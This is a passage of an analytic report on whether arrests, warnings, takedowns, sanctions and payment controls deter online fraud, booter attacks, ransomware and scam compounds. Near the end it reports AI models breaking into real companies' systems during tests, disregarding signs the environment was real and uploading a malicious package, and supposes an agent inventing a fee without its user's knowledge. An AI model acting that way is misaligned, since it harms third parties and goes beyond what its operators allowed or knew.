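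Arrests can rise while the risk of arrest falls. The 2026 arrest figure for Africa is 21 percent higher than the 2025 figure. If AI had helped offenders commit twice as many frauds over the same period, arrests per fraud would have fallen by about 40 percent. Arrest counts also depend on how many countries take part, how long an operation lasts, and whether police include arrests they would have made anyway. Some of those arrested may be innocent or victims of trafficking. Interpol could make its figures more useful by reporting a year later how many of those arrested went to prison, how many are awaiting trial, and how many the police released.

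## What warnings, arrests and takedowns have done to online crime

How much an arrest deters other offenders depends on how they judge their own risk. They base that judgment on their own crimes, what happens to people they know, and publicity.

### How offenders estimate their risk

In 2011 the economist Shamena Anwar and the criminologist Thomas Loughran measured how an arrest changes an offender's beliefs. They used repeated interviews with about 1,300 young people in Philadelphia and Phoenix whom courts had found guilty of serious offences. The interviewers asked about recent crimes and arrests, and how likely the young people thought they were to get caught for various offences. Being arrested for a crime, rather than getting away with it, raised an offender's estimate by about 6 percent. Experienced offenders changed their estimates less than beginners did.

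That difference is what we would expect if offenders keep a rough tally. Suppose a person's belief is equivalent to having seen *n* offences, of which *k* led to an arrest. After *m* more offences and *a* more arrests, his estimate is

*(k + a) / (n + m)*

A beginner who bases his estimate on ten offences and one arrest puts the risk of arrest at 10 percent. His estimate rises to 18 percent if the police arrest him after his next offence and falls to 9 percent if they do not. For someone who has seen 1,000 offences and ten arrests, one more arrest raises the estimate only from 1 to 1.1 percent.

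AI could speed up this learning. If the beginner has a model run 1,000 scam conversations and no arrest follows, his estimate of the risk of arrest falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. Fraud investigations are slow, so he would be judging too early, but he would feel safe until the police came.

An offender can judge his risk of arrest from other people's arrests as well as his own, but a fraudster who works alone may not know anyone the police have arrested. Publicity could inform him, though its effect may fade, as it apparently did after Britain introduced its drink-driving limit in 1967. Publicity can also backfire. In research by Isak Ladegaard, cited in *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019), revenue on online drug markets appeared to rise after widely reported sentences.

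### A warning to romance fraudsters

Researchers can also send news of an arrest directly to offenders. In *The Restrictive Deterrent Effect of Warning Messages Sent to Active Romance Fraudsters*, Wang, Howell and colleagues (2020) collected 546 email addresses that victims had reported to a website listing romance scammers. They randomly assigned each address to receive one of three messages. The warning accused the recipient of scamming innocent people, mentioned a friend's recent arrest "for the same offense" and a possible five years in prison, and told the recipient to stop. The second message offered money for a flight to visit the sender, and the third said only "Hey".

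About a quarter of the messages failed to send, which left 405 addresses.

| Message | Addresses reached | Share that replied |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 139 | 9% |
| "Hey" | 138 | 17% |
| Offer of money | 128 | 22% |

The reply rate for the other two messages combined was 20 percent. Wang and colleagues interpret the difference as restrictive deterrence, in which fear makes active offenders offend less.

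But the warning also showed the fraudster that the sender had recognized the scam and was not going to pay. In the profit formula *pF − c − qS*, this lowered *p*, the chance of payment, to almost nothing, regardless of any effect on *q*, the perceived risk of punishment. Even a fraudster with no fear of prison would have ignored the warning and written to better prospects. The offer of money promised the most and got the most replies, which also fits this explanation.

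A fourth message that accused the recipient without mentioning an arrest could have helped to separate the two explanations. If it had drawn as few replies as the warning, the threat of arrest would have added nothing. The warning also mentioned an arrest and a prison term together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of certainty from that of severity. The fairest comparison is with "Hey", which contained no promise or threat, and that difference is only just statistically significant.

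Wang and colleagues also report that responses to the warning averaged 1.8 words, compared with 11 for the other messages. This result is weaker than it looks, because the averages count silence as a reply of zero words and so partly repeat the finding that fewer people replied. Among actual replies, the averages were about 19 and 56 words, and the higher average includes one reply of 529 words.

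Among those who replied, 38 percent of the people who got the warning tried to continue the conversation without denying wrongdoing, compared with 88 percent of those who got other messages. But the other messages had not accused anyone, so there was nothing to deny. Seven of the 13 people who answered the warning denied wrongdoing. One claimed somebody had hacked the account, and another threatened to have the sender jailed for defamation.

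The experiment measured only replies, so Wang and colleagues could not tell whether a fraudster who did not answer the warning wrote to another target a minute later. They also note that one person may have controlled several addresses and could therefore have received both the warning and the offer of money. Reply rates would be an even poorer measure now, because a fraudster whose software answers every message for a cent or two has little reason to ignore unpromising ones.

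### Warning banners on decoy computers

*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments on how intruders behave after a warning. The researchers set up decoy computers, some of which displayed a warning banner once an intruder had broken in. The first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502.

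The banner made intrusions significantly shorter, but it did not make them rarer or make intruders leave at once. It shortened repeat visits less on computers with a lot of bandwidth. These computers are more useful for sending spam or attacking other machines, so intruders may have accepted more risk for a larger gain, as Becker's model predicts.

A shorter intrusion can be just as harmful, since someone can copy a password file or install a program in seconds. In a randomised experiment, Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017) therefore looked at the commands intruders entered. A warning made intruders without administrator rights less likely to explore the system or change its files. It had no such effect on intruders with administrator rights, who can do the most damage. Those intruders may have been more skilled and confident, or may have had more to gain by staying. The experiment can't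 show which explanation is right, because the researchers randomly assigned the warnings but not the administrator rights.

A warning banner also works only if a person reads it. If an AI agent carries out the intrusion unattended, the person who would go to prison may never see the banner.

### Court cases, takedowns and search adverts

The most detailed evidence on police action against online crime concerns booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. A subscription typically costs $10 to $20 a month, and many customers are young people who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game.

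Researchers can count many of these attacks without relying on victims' reports. In a common method, the attacker sends small requests to badly configured machines and forges the victim's address as the return address. The machines then flood the victim with much larger replies. Researchers run decoys that look like such machines and record each attempt to use them.

Collier and colleagues modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019 in roughly this form:

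*log(expected attacks) = a + b × week + season + d × intervention*

A coefficient *d* means that attacks differed from the expected number by a factor of *e^d*. For an FBI operation in December 2018, *d* was −0.393, so attacks were about 32 percent below the expected trend. Attacks had been growing by about 1 percent a week.

| Event | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
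| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, and other events, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI operation against many booters, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

Collier and colleagues concluded that court cases had no consistent effect on attacks. The largest fall followed the Mirai sentencing, but it varied greatly between countries, and other events may have disrupted the market at the same time. Several other widely reported sentences had no visible effect. The vDOS sentencing had no significant effect on attacks in the United States, Germany or Poland.

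Some of the matches in the table could be coincidences, because Collier and colleagues first looked for periods when attacks fell below the level their model predicted and then linked them to known events, of which there were about 15. Coincidence is less likely for the takedowns because attacks changed differently across countries. After police seized Webstresser, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but not significantly in Russia, where users had less reason to fear extradition. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146 percent for four weeks, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

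In December 2018, the FBI made three arrests, seized 15 web domains and closed two of the three largest booters. The third ended up with about 60 percent of the market. Growth resumed in March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

Britain's National Crime Agency tried a cheaper approach, buying Google adverts that appeared when people in Britain searched for booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. The adverts, which ran from late December 2017 to June 2018, warned that such attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on Britain with attacks on the United States, using an index set to 100 for both countries in June 2016. The slope of the American trend line rose from 5.3 during 2017 to 6.8 during the campaign, while the British slope fell from 3.2 to −0.1. Attacks on Britain stayed flat for seven or eight months and began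 to grow again in August 2018, about two months after the adverts stopped.

The comparison assumes that British attackers mostly attack British victims, which is plausible for gamers. Something other than the adverts may have held British attacks down. For example, a British court sentenced a 19-year-old over vDOS in the month the adverts began. Later campaigns in other European countries had mixed effects.

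Collier and colleagues argue that the adverts undermined a common belief among booter users that such attacks do little harm and are effectively legal. They don't think the adverts worked through classical deterrence, in which offenders weigh a higher risk of punishment. Fraudsters already know that fraud is a crime, so an advert could not correct the same mistake in them.

### Takedowns in 2022 and 2023

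Police carried out a much larger operation on 14 December 2022, when the FBI seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. American prosecutors charged six people. British officers arrested an 18-year-old in Devon and promised to visit British users in the coming months, according to the National Crime Agency's *DDoS-for-hire services taken out in international operation* (2022). In May 2023, police seized another 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had lost a domain in December.

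Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that 25 of the 48 booters seized in December returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May returned, typically within two days. But most had lost their customers, and traffic to the new sites was 80 to 90 percent lower than to the old ones.

Vu and colleagues used four sets of attack counts. The percentages in this table are calculated from their model's coefficients, as they were for the 2018 operation. UDP is the protocol booters commonly exploit for reflected attacks.

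| Source of the counts | Weekly attacks before and after the December 2022 seizures | Modelled change, December 2022 | Modelled change, Christmas 2021 (no takedown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | Not significant |
| Security firm Netscout, UDP attacks | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own figures | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | Not significant |

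Vu and colleagues put the fall at 20 to 40 percent and found that it lasted at most about six weeks. They caution that this estimate of its size may be an upper limit, because attacks often decline around Christmas. In two of the four datasets, attacks fell about as much at Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown. But all four datasets showed a significant fall only in December 2022. The May 2023 seizures had no significant effect in any of them.

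The police also tried to make customers distrust the market. The National Crime Agency set up fake booters that warned people about the law after they registered. These sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, but interest faded after about a week. On HackForums, users advised each other to stay away from such sites. Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest there than researchers had found five years earlier, when users mostly mocked the police as unskilled. They based this on a small number of posts, and people who post on a forum may not be typical of booter customers.

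Some operators seem to have been frightened too. Of the 23 booters that did not return after December, two had operators who openly gave up and offered their domains or source code for sale, or looked for freelance work. The operators of the other 21 gave no explanation, and may have been frightened, lost interest or started a new business under another name.

### Warnings to 75,000 users

Operation PowerOFF, the campaign against booters, has continued. In late 2024 police seized 27 more platforms and arrested three administrators in France and Germany, according to the National Crime Agency. In April 2026, an action week involving 21 countries led to four arrests and the seizure of 53 domains, The Brussels Times reported in *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). Police also sent emails and letters to more than 75,000 users they had identified.

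That is nearly 19,000 warnings for every arrest. A personal warning may be more convincing than a news report, because it shows that the police have connected the user with the offence. The Danish men who gave DNA samples received a similar notice. But investigators had found about three million accounts, according to Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* (2026), so at most about one in 40 received a warning. Users who hear of many warnings and few arrests may also conclude that nothing worse than a warning will happen to them.

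Police could test such warnings at little cost. They could send a randomly chosen half of the letters a few months after the rest, then compare how many people in each group used other booters that police later seized.

In September 2026 the US Department of Justice seized a domain of the booter NightmareStresser, after seizing another in 2022. The site had more than 550,000 users (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*). The department has seized more than 100 booter domains in eight years but charged only 12 people. An operator in the United States may still face a considerable risk, since the market has only a few dozen large sites. Customers are much less likely to be prosecuted, because police generally prefer to warn users, many of whom they believe are minors.

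The security company Link11 counted 42 percent fewer denial-of-service attacks on European organisations in the first half of 2026, but the largest attacks were more powerful (Woollacott, 2026, *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control*). The police operations may have driven out casual attackers and left the committed ones. But half of that period came before the April action, and Link11's count has no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the fall the police caused.

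### Ransomware after the LockBit takedown

Ransomware offenders are more like professional fraudsters than booter customers are, because their motive is money. LockBit, the largest ransomware group of 2023, supplied software and a website to independent criminals called affiliates. The affiliates carried out the attacks and gave LockBit 20 percent of each ransom, according to Trend Micro's *Operation Cronos Aftermath*.

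On 19 February 2024, an international police operation called Cronos took over LockBit's websites and internal systems. Affiliates who logged in found a police message addressing them by username. LockBit resurfaced within a week, but it was much weaker. In May, police named the group's alleged leader, a Russian whom Western authorities could not arrest.

Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* counted 154 victims that LockBit claimed between its relaunch in late February and 16 May, compared with 268 in the same period of 2023. At least 48 of the 154 were victims of older attacks that LockBit listed again. Excluding them, the number of claimed victims fell by about 60 percent rather than 43 percent. *Inside LockBit* (2025) cites a Chainalysis estimate that the group's revenue fell by almost 80 percent.

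These before-and-after counts by security companies cover only LockBit. Its affiliates could take their skills and their access to victims' networks to another group, and rivals such as RansomHub recruited some of them. If every affiliate had moved, LockBit's revenue would have collapsed even if the takedown had prevented no attacks.

Figures for ransomware as a whole are therefore more useful, but harder to interpret. Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments to all groups fell from about $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. But another large group, ALPHV, collapsed in March 2024 after its leaders kept a $22 million ransom without paying the affiliate who carried out the attack. More victims may also have refused to pay. A year after the takedown, a British police official told Computer Weekly that the number of ransomware attacks had levelled off. He credited Cronos, other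 operations and greater awareness among companies, and expected attacks to rise again unless police kept up the pressure.

Police have continued these takedowns, but the effects of the latest ones are too recent to measure. In November 2026 an international operation targeted Gootloader, malicious software that gave ransomware groups a way into their victims' computers. Police seized 218 domains and cleaned 681 infected websites, according to the Dutch police press release *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026).

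### Fear, lost infrastructure and displacement

A takedown can reduce crime by frightening offenders or by removing a tool they need. Displacement, in which offenders switch to another supplier, weakens both effects. Suppose the seized booters had carried out 40 percent of all attacks. If nobody switched and no other customers were deterred, attacks would fall by 40 percent. A smaller fall would mean that some customers had moved to other booters, and a larger one would mean that people had also stopped using sites that still worked. But if deterrence and displacement both occurred, they could cancel out, and attacks could still fall by 40 percent.

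The speed of the recovery is easier to explain by lost infrastructure than by lasting fear. After December 2022, UDP attacks fell significantly while other types did not, which is consistent with the loss of particular suppliers being the main cause. Some booters only resell attacks they buy from larger ones, so a single seizure can disable several sites. Some customers' software was still sending orders to seized booters months later, so these customers had apparently not noticed the takedown and could hardly have been deterred by it.

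An earlier measure worked without any threat of arrest. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, many operators switched to Bitcoin, but only 11 percent of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal did the same. The others may have found Bitcoin too much trouble.

There is also direct evidence of displacement. About a quarter of the visitors to the sites seized in 2022 and 2023 tried more than one of them. After the 2018 operation, the surviving large booter gained customers, whereas in 2023 attacks recovered mainly because new, smaller booters appeared. But small booters sometimes stopped working when too many customers arrived at once, which may have given the police a few extra weeks.

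The search adverts are the best evidence that a message alone can reduce crime, since they involved no takedowns or arrests. Even there, fear of arrest may have mattered less than learning that the attacks were illegal. Researchers cannot tell from the takedowns how much arrests add, because police usually seized websites and arrested operators at the same time. Collier and colleagues leave open whether arrests are essential to a takedown's effect, but point out that an arrest should stop the same operator from opening a new site the next day.

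### What would differ for fraud

Fraudsters have more to lose by stopping than booter customers do. Suppose a booter customer pays $20 for a month of attacks that he values at $30, a gain of $10. If he considers punishment as bad as losing $50,000, Becker's model implies that he will stop once he thinks the monthly risk exceeds 0.02 percent. A fraudster who earns $2,000 a month and fears punishment equally would continue until he thought the risk had reached 4 percent, 200 times as high. A warning letter might therefore deter the booter customer but not the fraudster.

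Booter customers are also easier to identify. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary of the study by Vu and colleagues, describes the typical customer as young and inexperienced. Only about 2 percent of visits to the seized sites came through a service that hides the visitor's IP address. Many professional fraudsters routinely hide theirs, so police may not know where to send them a warning.

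People who depend on fraud for their income are more likely to look for another supplier, as some LockBit affiliates did, than to quit. They may also have savings to last through a six-week disruption. AI could shorten such a disruption by helping suppliers rebuild their software or by letting fraudsters make what they used to buy.

But many fraudsters depend on shared suppliers, such as iSpoof, the British site that let callers display false telephone numbers. Seizing such a service removes a tool and gives the police a customer list. They could then investigate the heavy users and warn the rest. Beginners who have bought a single phishing kit may respond much as booter customers do, especially if they have no other criminal income. Search adverts could reach people looking for their first kit, but not established gangs that buy from people they know.

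England and Wales have about 4.5 million frauds a year, so even a six-week fall of 30 percent would prevent about 156,000 of them, if fraudsters did not make up for lost time afterwards. To detect such a fall, researchers would need a weekly count that does not depend on victims' reports. They could get one by setting up decoy email addresses and phone numbers and recording how many scam attempts each receives.

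## Offenders the threat of punishment does not reach

Deterrence requires that a person can choose not to offend and that somebody will punish him if he does. These conditions do not hold for many of the people behind online fraud and intrusion. A trafficked worker in a scam compound cannot refuse to work, and the boss may have bribed the police. A hacker who works for a government has little to fear from it. When an AI system breaks into a stranger's computer by mistake, perhaps nobody chose to commit a crime.

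### People forced to commit fraud

At least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in scam operations in Southeast Asia, according to estimates in *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR). Recruiters deceived most of them about the work or the conditions. Former workers told OHCHR that managers locked the gates, took their passports and tortured people who missed their targets.

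Becker's model leaves out the cost of refusing to offend. If managers inflict a punishment *t* on a worker who refuses, he will commit the fraud when

*b + t > p × s*

A worker whose managers threaten him may commit fraud even if he earns nothing from it (*b* = 0). To deter him, a court would have to threaten him with something worse than the managers do. The threat of prosecution can even help the managers, who tell workers that the authorities will punish them if they leave.

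Under the non-punishment principle, states should not punish trafficked people for crimes they committed as a direct result of being trafficked. The principle appears in Article 14 of the anti-trafficking convention of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). An ASEAN guideline from June 2025 applies it to serious crimes, including online scams. Under international law, a person who agreed to go can still be a trafficking victim if recruiters deceived or coerced them. The principle does not protect someone who joined willingly and could have left.

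Officials have to tell these people apart, which can be difficult. Some workers knew they would be committing fraud but not that they would be prisoners. One man told OHCHR that managers had ordered him to beat others. Willing recruits may also claim to be victims. Screeners can check whether a worker had his passport, could leave the building and received his wages. In Thailand, charities helped 34 people whom the authorities had arrested after they left the compounds. Some of the 34 spent years in detention, and a court cleared eight of them in July 2025.

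The mix of forced and willing workers may be changing. The UN's migration agency reported a sharp rise in trafficking into scam centres (The Straits Times, *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging*, 2026). But *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) reports that analysts who follow recruitment on Telegram see more people applying voluntarily. Some post CVs listing the markets they have targeted and the size of the teams they have managed. Punishment could deter these applicants, except those who have no other way to pay their debts.

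### Where the compounds went

Cambodia began a crackdown on scams in July 2025 and stepped it up early in 2026. By the end of October 2026, the authorities had raided 972 sites and put 5,032 suspects in pretrial detention, according to Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026). The scam industry had employed an estimated 100,000 people in the country, according to the Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP's report on stranded workers after Cambodia's crackdown* (2026). Thousands of former workers ended up on the streets without money or papers. The government says it screens everyone, but the anti-trafficking group Eos Collective has seen no evidence of adequate screening.

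Outsiders have disputed the Cambodian government's account of its success. In June 2026, Amnesty International found that the authorities had intervened at only 24 of the 86 scam centres it had identified, according to AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026). In late August, the government announced that no compounds remained. By then it had raided 624 sites, according to ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026). That was 348 more than about ten weeks earlier, so the government either found that many new sites or changed how it counts them. Many of the later sites may have been small. The government's deportation figures also conflict, with 58,266 people deported by August but only 23,760 by October.

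Many scam operations moved. In Sri Lanka, police arrested more than 1,000 foreigners over alleged cybercrime in the first months of 2026. *Sri Lanka emerging as a new base for Asia's scam networks* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites investigators who say visa-free travel, available buildings, good telecommunications and an informal money transfer system attracted the gangs. *How global scammers use U.S. tech to fleece people* (Associated Press and *Frontline*, 2026) reports that satellite images showed at least 25 new compounds deep inside Myanmar after a crackdown along the Thai border in late 2025.

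In October 2026, police in the Vietnamese province of Thanh Hoa charged 89 people who had allegedly used equipment brought from Cambodia to run romance scams from a hotel since June. According to Le, the group avoided Vietnamese staff and Vietnamese victims so that local police would not notice it. This is restrictive deterrence, since the group responded to the risk of arrest without giving up fraud.

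Moving a fraud operation costs little. The Vietnamese investigator Ngo Minh Hieu told Le that a 15-person operation costs less than $4,000 to start, because a newcomer can buy scripts, stolen data and money laundering on Telegram. At that price, the Thanh Hoa group could have replaced its set-up for about $24,000, roughly 1 percent of the nearly $2 million that police think it took. Losing only computers and phones in a raid is a minor expense for such a group.

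Many of the Cambodian compounds do seem to have closed, since the charity Blue Dragon reported a drastic decrease in calls from trafficked people. But the crackdown did not cause all of the expansion abroad. An official of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) had already described it as partly natural growth and partly a hedge against future disruption, according to Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*. UNODC put losses in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand at up to $114.1 billion in 2025, but that was before most of the raids, so it is too early to say whether the crackdown reduced fraud or mainly moved it.

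### If AI replaces the workers

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them low-level scammers, for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff found victims and built their trust, mostly by following scripts. The other 13 percent managed the business, ran its technology, persuaded victims to hand over large sums and laundered the money.

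AI could take over much of the scripted work. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat for a week with a person and with an AI system they believed was a person. When each partner then asked them to install a harmless app, 46 percent did so for the AI and 18 percent for the person. But the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and installing a free app is a much smaller request than handing over savings.

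So far, AI has mostly made each worker more productive. The Associated Press obtained records showing that one trafficked man in Myanmar had used AI-based software to target about 50,000 people in a month. People inside the industry told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI models. Falling prices may already have changed that, although a romance scam takes weeks and costs more to automate than Squire's patio-furniture scam.

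If AI replaced all the scripted work, about 39 of the 300 people would remain. The operation would no longer need dormitories or guards, so it could fit into a few flats and would be harder to spot. It would also produce fewer witnesses. If each person has a 1 percent chance of giving the police information that leads to the organisers, the chance that at least one does so falls from 95 percent with 300 people to 32 percent with 39. The real figure for the 39 is probably lower, because managers have more to lose by talking.

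On the other hand, the police would have fewer trafficked workers to screen, and most of those they arrested would share responsibility for the fraud. The organisers would still need someone to receive the money, and might leave records with an AI company. AI would therefore probably make organisers harder to find through buildings and witnesses, but not through payments. It would also spare many people from forced labour.

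### Organisers with protection

The police may know who runs a compound. Former workers told OHCHR that officers visited compounds and took money, and that managers knew about raids in advance. UNODC concluded that large scam centres "could not exist without some official complicity". *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026), a worldwide survey of scam centres, lists political protection among six factors that strengthen them. Some of the centres it describes are inside prisons, so imprisonment does not always stop offenders.

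In terms of the enforcement chain, identification succeeds and arrest fails. If protection lowers an organiser's chance of punishment from *p₀* to *p₁*, he gains by buying it for any price below

*(p₀ − p₁) × s*

Suppose buying protection from corrupt officials cuts a scam organiser's risk of punishment from 10 to 1 percent, and he considers the punishment as bad as losing $20 million. He would pay up to $1.8 million for protection. If parliament doubles the penalty, he would pay up to $3.6 million, so a harsher law can enrich the officials without deterring him. In March 2026 Cambodia introduced sentences of up to life in prison for running online scams. Whether they deter organisers depends on whether officials keep selling protection.

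The US Congress has alleged that senior Cambodian politicians and relatives of the prime minister helped the industry, and has called for sanctions. According to the Associated Press, Cambodia has given no evidence of acting against such people, and its information minister did not answer detailed questions about the calls to prosecute them. The authorities have asked Interpol to help find 29 alleged ringleaders.

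Protection can also end suddenly. In October 2025 the United States indicted Chen Zhi, the head of Cambodia's Prince Group, over an alleged cryptocurrency fraud, and imposed sanctions together with Britain. The company denied wrongdoing. Cambodia, which had left Chen alone for years, then arrested him and removed him from the country. The Ming family, whose members China executed for running compounds in Myanmar, also lost its local power before the arrests. An organiser who sees such cases may fear losing his protector more than an ordinary police investigation.

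### Intruders who work for a state

Some intruders work for a government or an intelligence service. Others steal for themselves, while their government ignores the thefts as long as the victims are foreign. In both cases the state that could arrest them does not want to, and many states do not extradite their own citizens. A government hacker may also be unable to refuse an order. The FBI attributed the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 to North Korean hackers, who are unlikely to be able to quit even if they are charged in an American court.

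In December 2019 the United States indicted Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of the Russian group Evil Corp, and offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest. The US Treasury said he had worked for Russia's security service, the FSB. Britain's National Crime Agency later said that his father-in-law, a former FSB official, had used his influence to protect the group. But American sanctions made it legally risky for victims to pay ransoms to Evil Corp, and the group began to disguise its attacks with new software. The sanctions evidently made extortion harder for the group, even though nobody arrested Yakubets.

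Even offenders who are imprisoned may not serve their full sentences. In August 2024 the United States returned two convicted hackers to Russia in a prisoner exchange: Roman Seleznev, who had been sentenced to 27 years, and Vladislav Klyushin.

A government can sometimes deter another government when it cannot deter individual offenders. In 2015, after the United States had charged five Chinese officers and threatened sanctions, the two countries agreed not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain by hacking. The security company FireEye then observed far fewer Chinese intrusions, but the decline had begun about a year before the agreement, so other causes must have contributed. The threat put relations between the two countries at risk, and those matter more to a government than the freedom of five officers.

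AI may reduce the number of people a state needs for cyber operations. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. If fewer people are involved, other countries have fewer they might arrest when they travel abroad or persuade to talk.

### Harm that nobody intended

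In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), analysed four incidents. The testers had told the models that the test environment was simulated, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

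The threat of prison does not deter an AI model, and prosecutors cannot charge one because the law does not treat it as a person. The American law against hacking generally requires that someone intentionally entered a system without permission. Testers who believed they had isolated a model would probably lack that intent if it broke into another system. Fraud also requires intent, so prosecutors would have a similar difficulty if someone told an AI agent to sell his furniture and the agent invented a delivery fee without his knowledge.

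The victim may still be able to sue the developer or the company that ran the test for negligence. Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously. In the European Union, new product liability rules cover software placed on the market from 9 December 2026. People will have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Companies cannot claim under these rules, so the rules would not have helped the companies in Anthropic's cases. In the United States, a draft bill called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

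Liability can deter carelessness, because a developer can choose how well to isolate its tests. Suppose better isolation costs $200,000 and lowers the chance of an accident by five percentage points. If the developer would have to pay $10 million in damages for an accident, isolation saves it $500,000 on average. But if only one accident in four is discovered, the average saving falls to $125,000, which is less than the isolation costs. Deterrence therefore depends here too on the likelihood of discovery, which depends partly on companies disclosing their own accidents. They may be less willing to do so if disclosure leads to a lawsuit.

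### Targeting the people many frauds depend on

One reply is that the police need not reach everyone and could concentrate on the few people many frauds depend on, such as organisers, money launderers and sellers of tools. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) reports that UNODC found criminal groups in the region share financial and operational infrastructure, which supports this approach.

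Suppose a launderer handles the proceeds of 20,000 frauds a month, and his customers need two weeks to replace him. His arrest prevents about 10,000 frauds if the customers do not make up for lost time. If a caller commits 100 frauds a month and also takes two weeks to replace, his arrest prevents about 50. The police could spend up to 200 times as much on the launderer's case and still prevent at least as many frauds per dollar.

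Closing a marketplace where launderers advertise has limited effect if another soon replaces it. In May 2025 Telegram closed one linked to the Cambodian financial group Huione. The tracing firm Elliptic reported that merchants moved to a rival, Tudou Guarantee, in which Huione owned a stake. Specialisation also makes individuals harder to prosecute, according to JURIST's *UN report exposes explosive growth of Southeast Asian crime syndicates* (2026). A launderer may never speak to a victim, and a prosecutor may have to prove that the launderer knew where the money came from.

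Sanctions and asset seizures can reach these offenders without an arrest. In the Prince Group case, American authorities seized 127,000 bitcoins, which OHCHR valued at $14 billion. That is about a third of what the scam industry in the Mekong region is worth each year, which one estimate puts at $43.8 billion. Prosecutors still have to establish their claim to the money. In October 2026 Cambodia announced that it had seized $1 billion in assets from another alleged network. Sanctions require much less evidence than a conviction, so governments can impose them more quickly, but with a greater risk of punishing an innocent business.

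Smaller assets are easier to replace. Over four days in May 2026, an American task force and several technology companies disrupted more than 1.4 million accounts linked to scam networks. Gressel and colleagues report that social media profiles with identity documents often cost $70 to $100. If one in ten of the disrupted accounts cost $70 to replace, the total would be about $10 million, a tiny fraction of the industry's income. The approach therefore seems most useful against large stores of money and specialists whom gangs cannot replace quickly.

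### Taking away the profit

Criminologists distinguish punishing offenders from situational crime prevention, which makes a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) recommends situational prevention partly because so many reported cases never end in punishment. Blocking a payment keeps the money from a protected organiser or a state hacker just as it does from any other offender.

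In the earlier example of a $500 fraud, a 0.1 percent risk of losing the equivalent of $50,000 costs the fraudster $50 on average. If banks stop half of these payments, his average takings fall by $250. The police would have to raise the risk from 0.1 to 0.6 percent to cost him as much through punishment. With the risk still at 0.1 percent, the fraud would remain profitable until banks stopped 90 percent of the payments.

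Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days while they contact the customer. The delay gives a victim time to think, but it also holds up legitimate payments. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a bank's software flags 80 percent of the fraudulent payments and 1 percent of the others, the bank will delay about 12 legitimate payments for every fraudulent one.

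Once money has left a victim's account, the bank has to freeze it before someone moves it on. The FBI's Recovery Asset Team contacts banks after victims report a transfer. In 2024 it tried to stop about $848 million in roughly 3,000 cases and froze $562 million, or 66 percent. The frozen money was still only about 3.4 percent of the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI that year, because many victims report too late and the team cannot act on every complaint.

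Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money to another British account, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. In the first three months, victims got back 86 percent of the money lost in the cases covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. By contrast, the three largest banks behind the American payment service Zelle reimbursed scam victims 12 percent of the time in 2023, according to a US Senate investigation that Satyam and colleagues cite.

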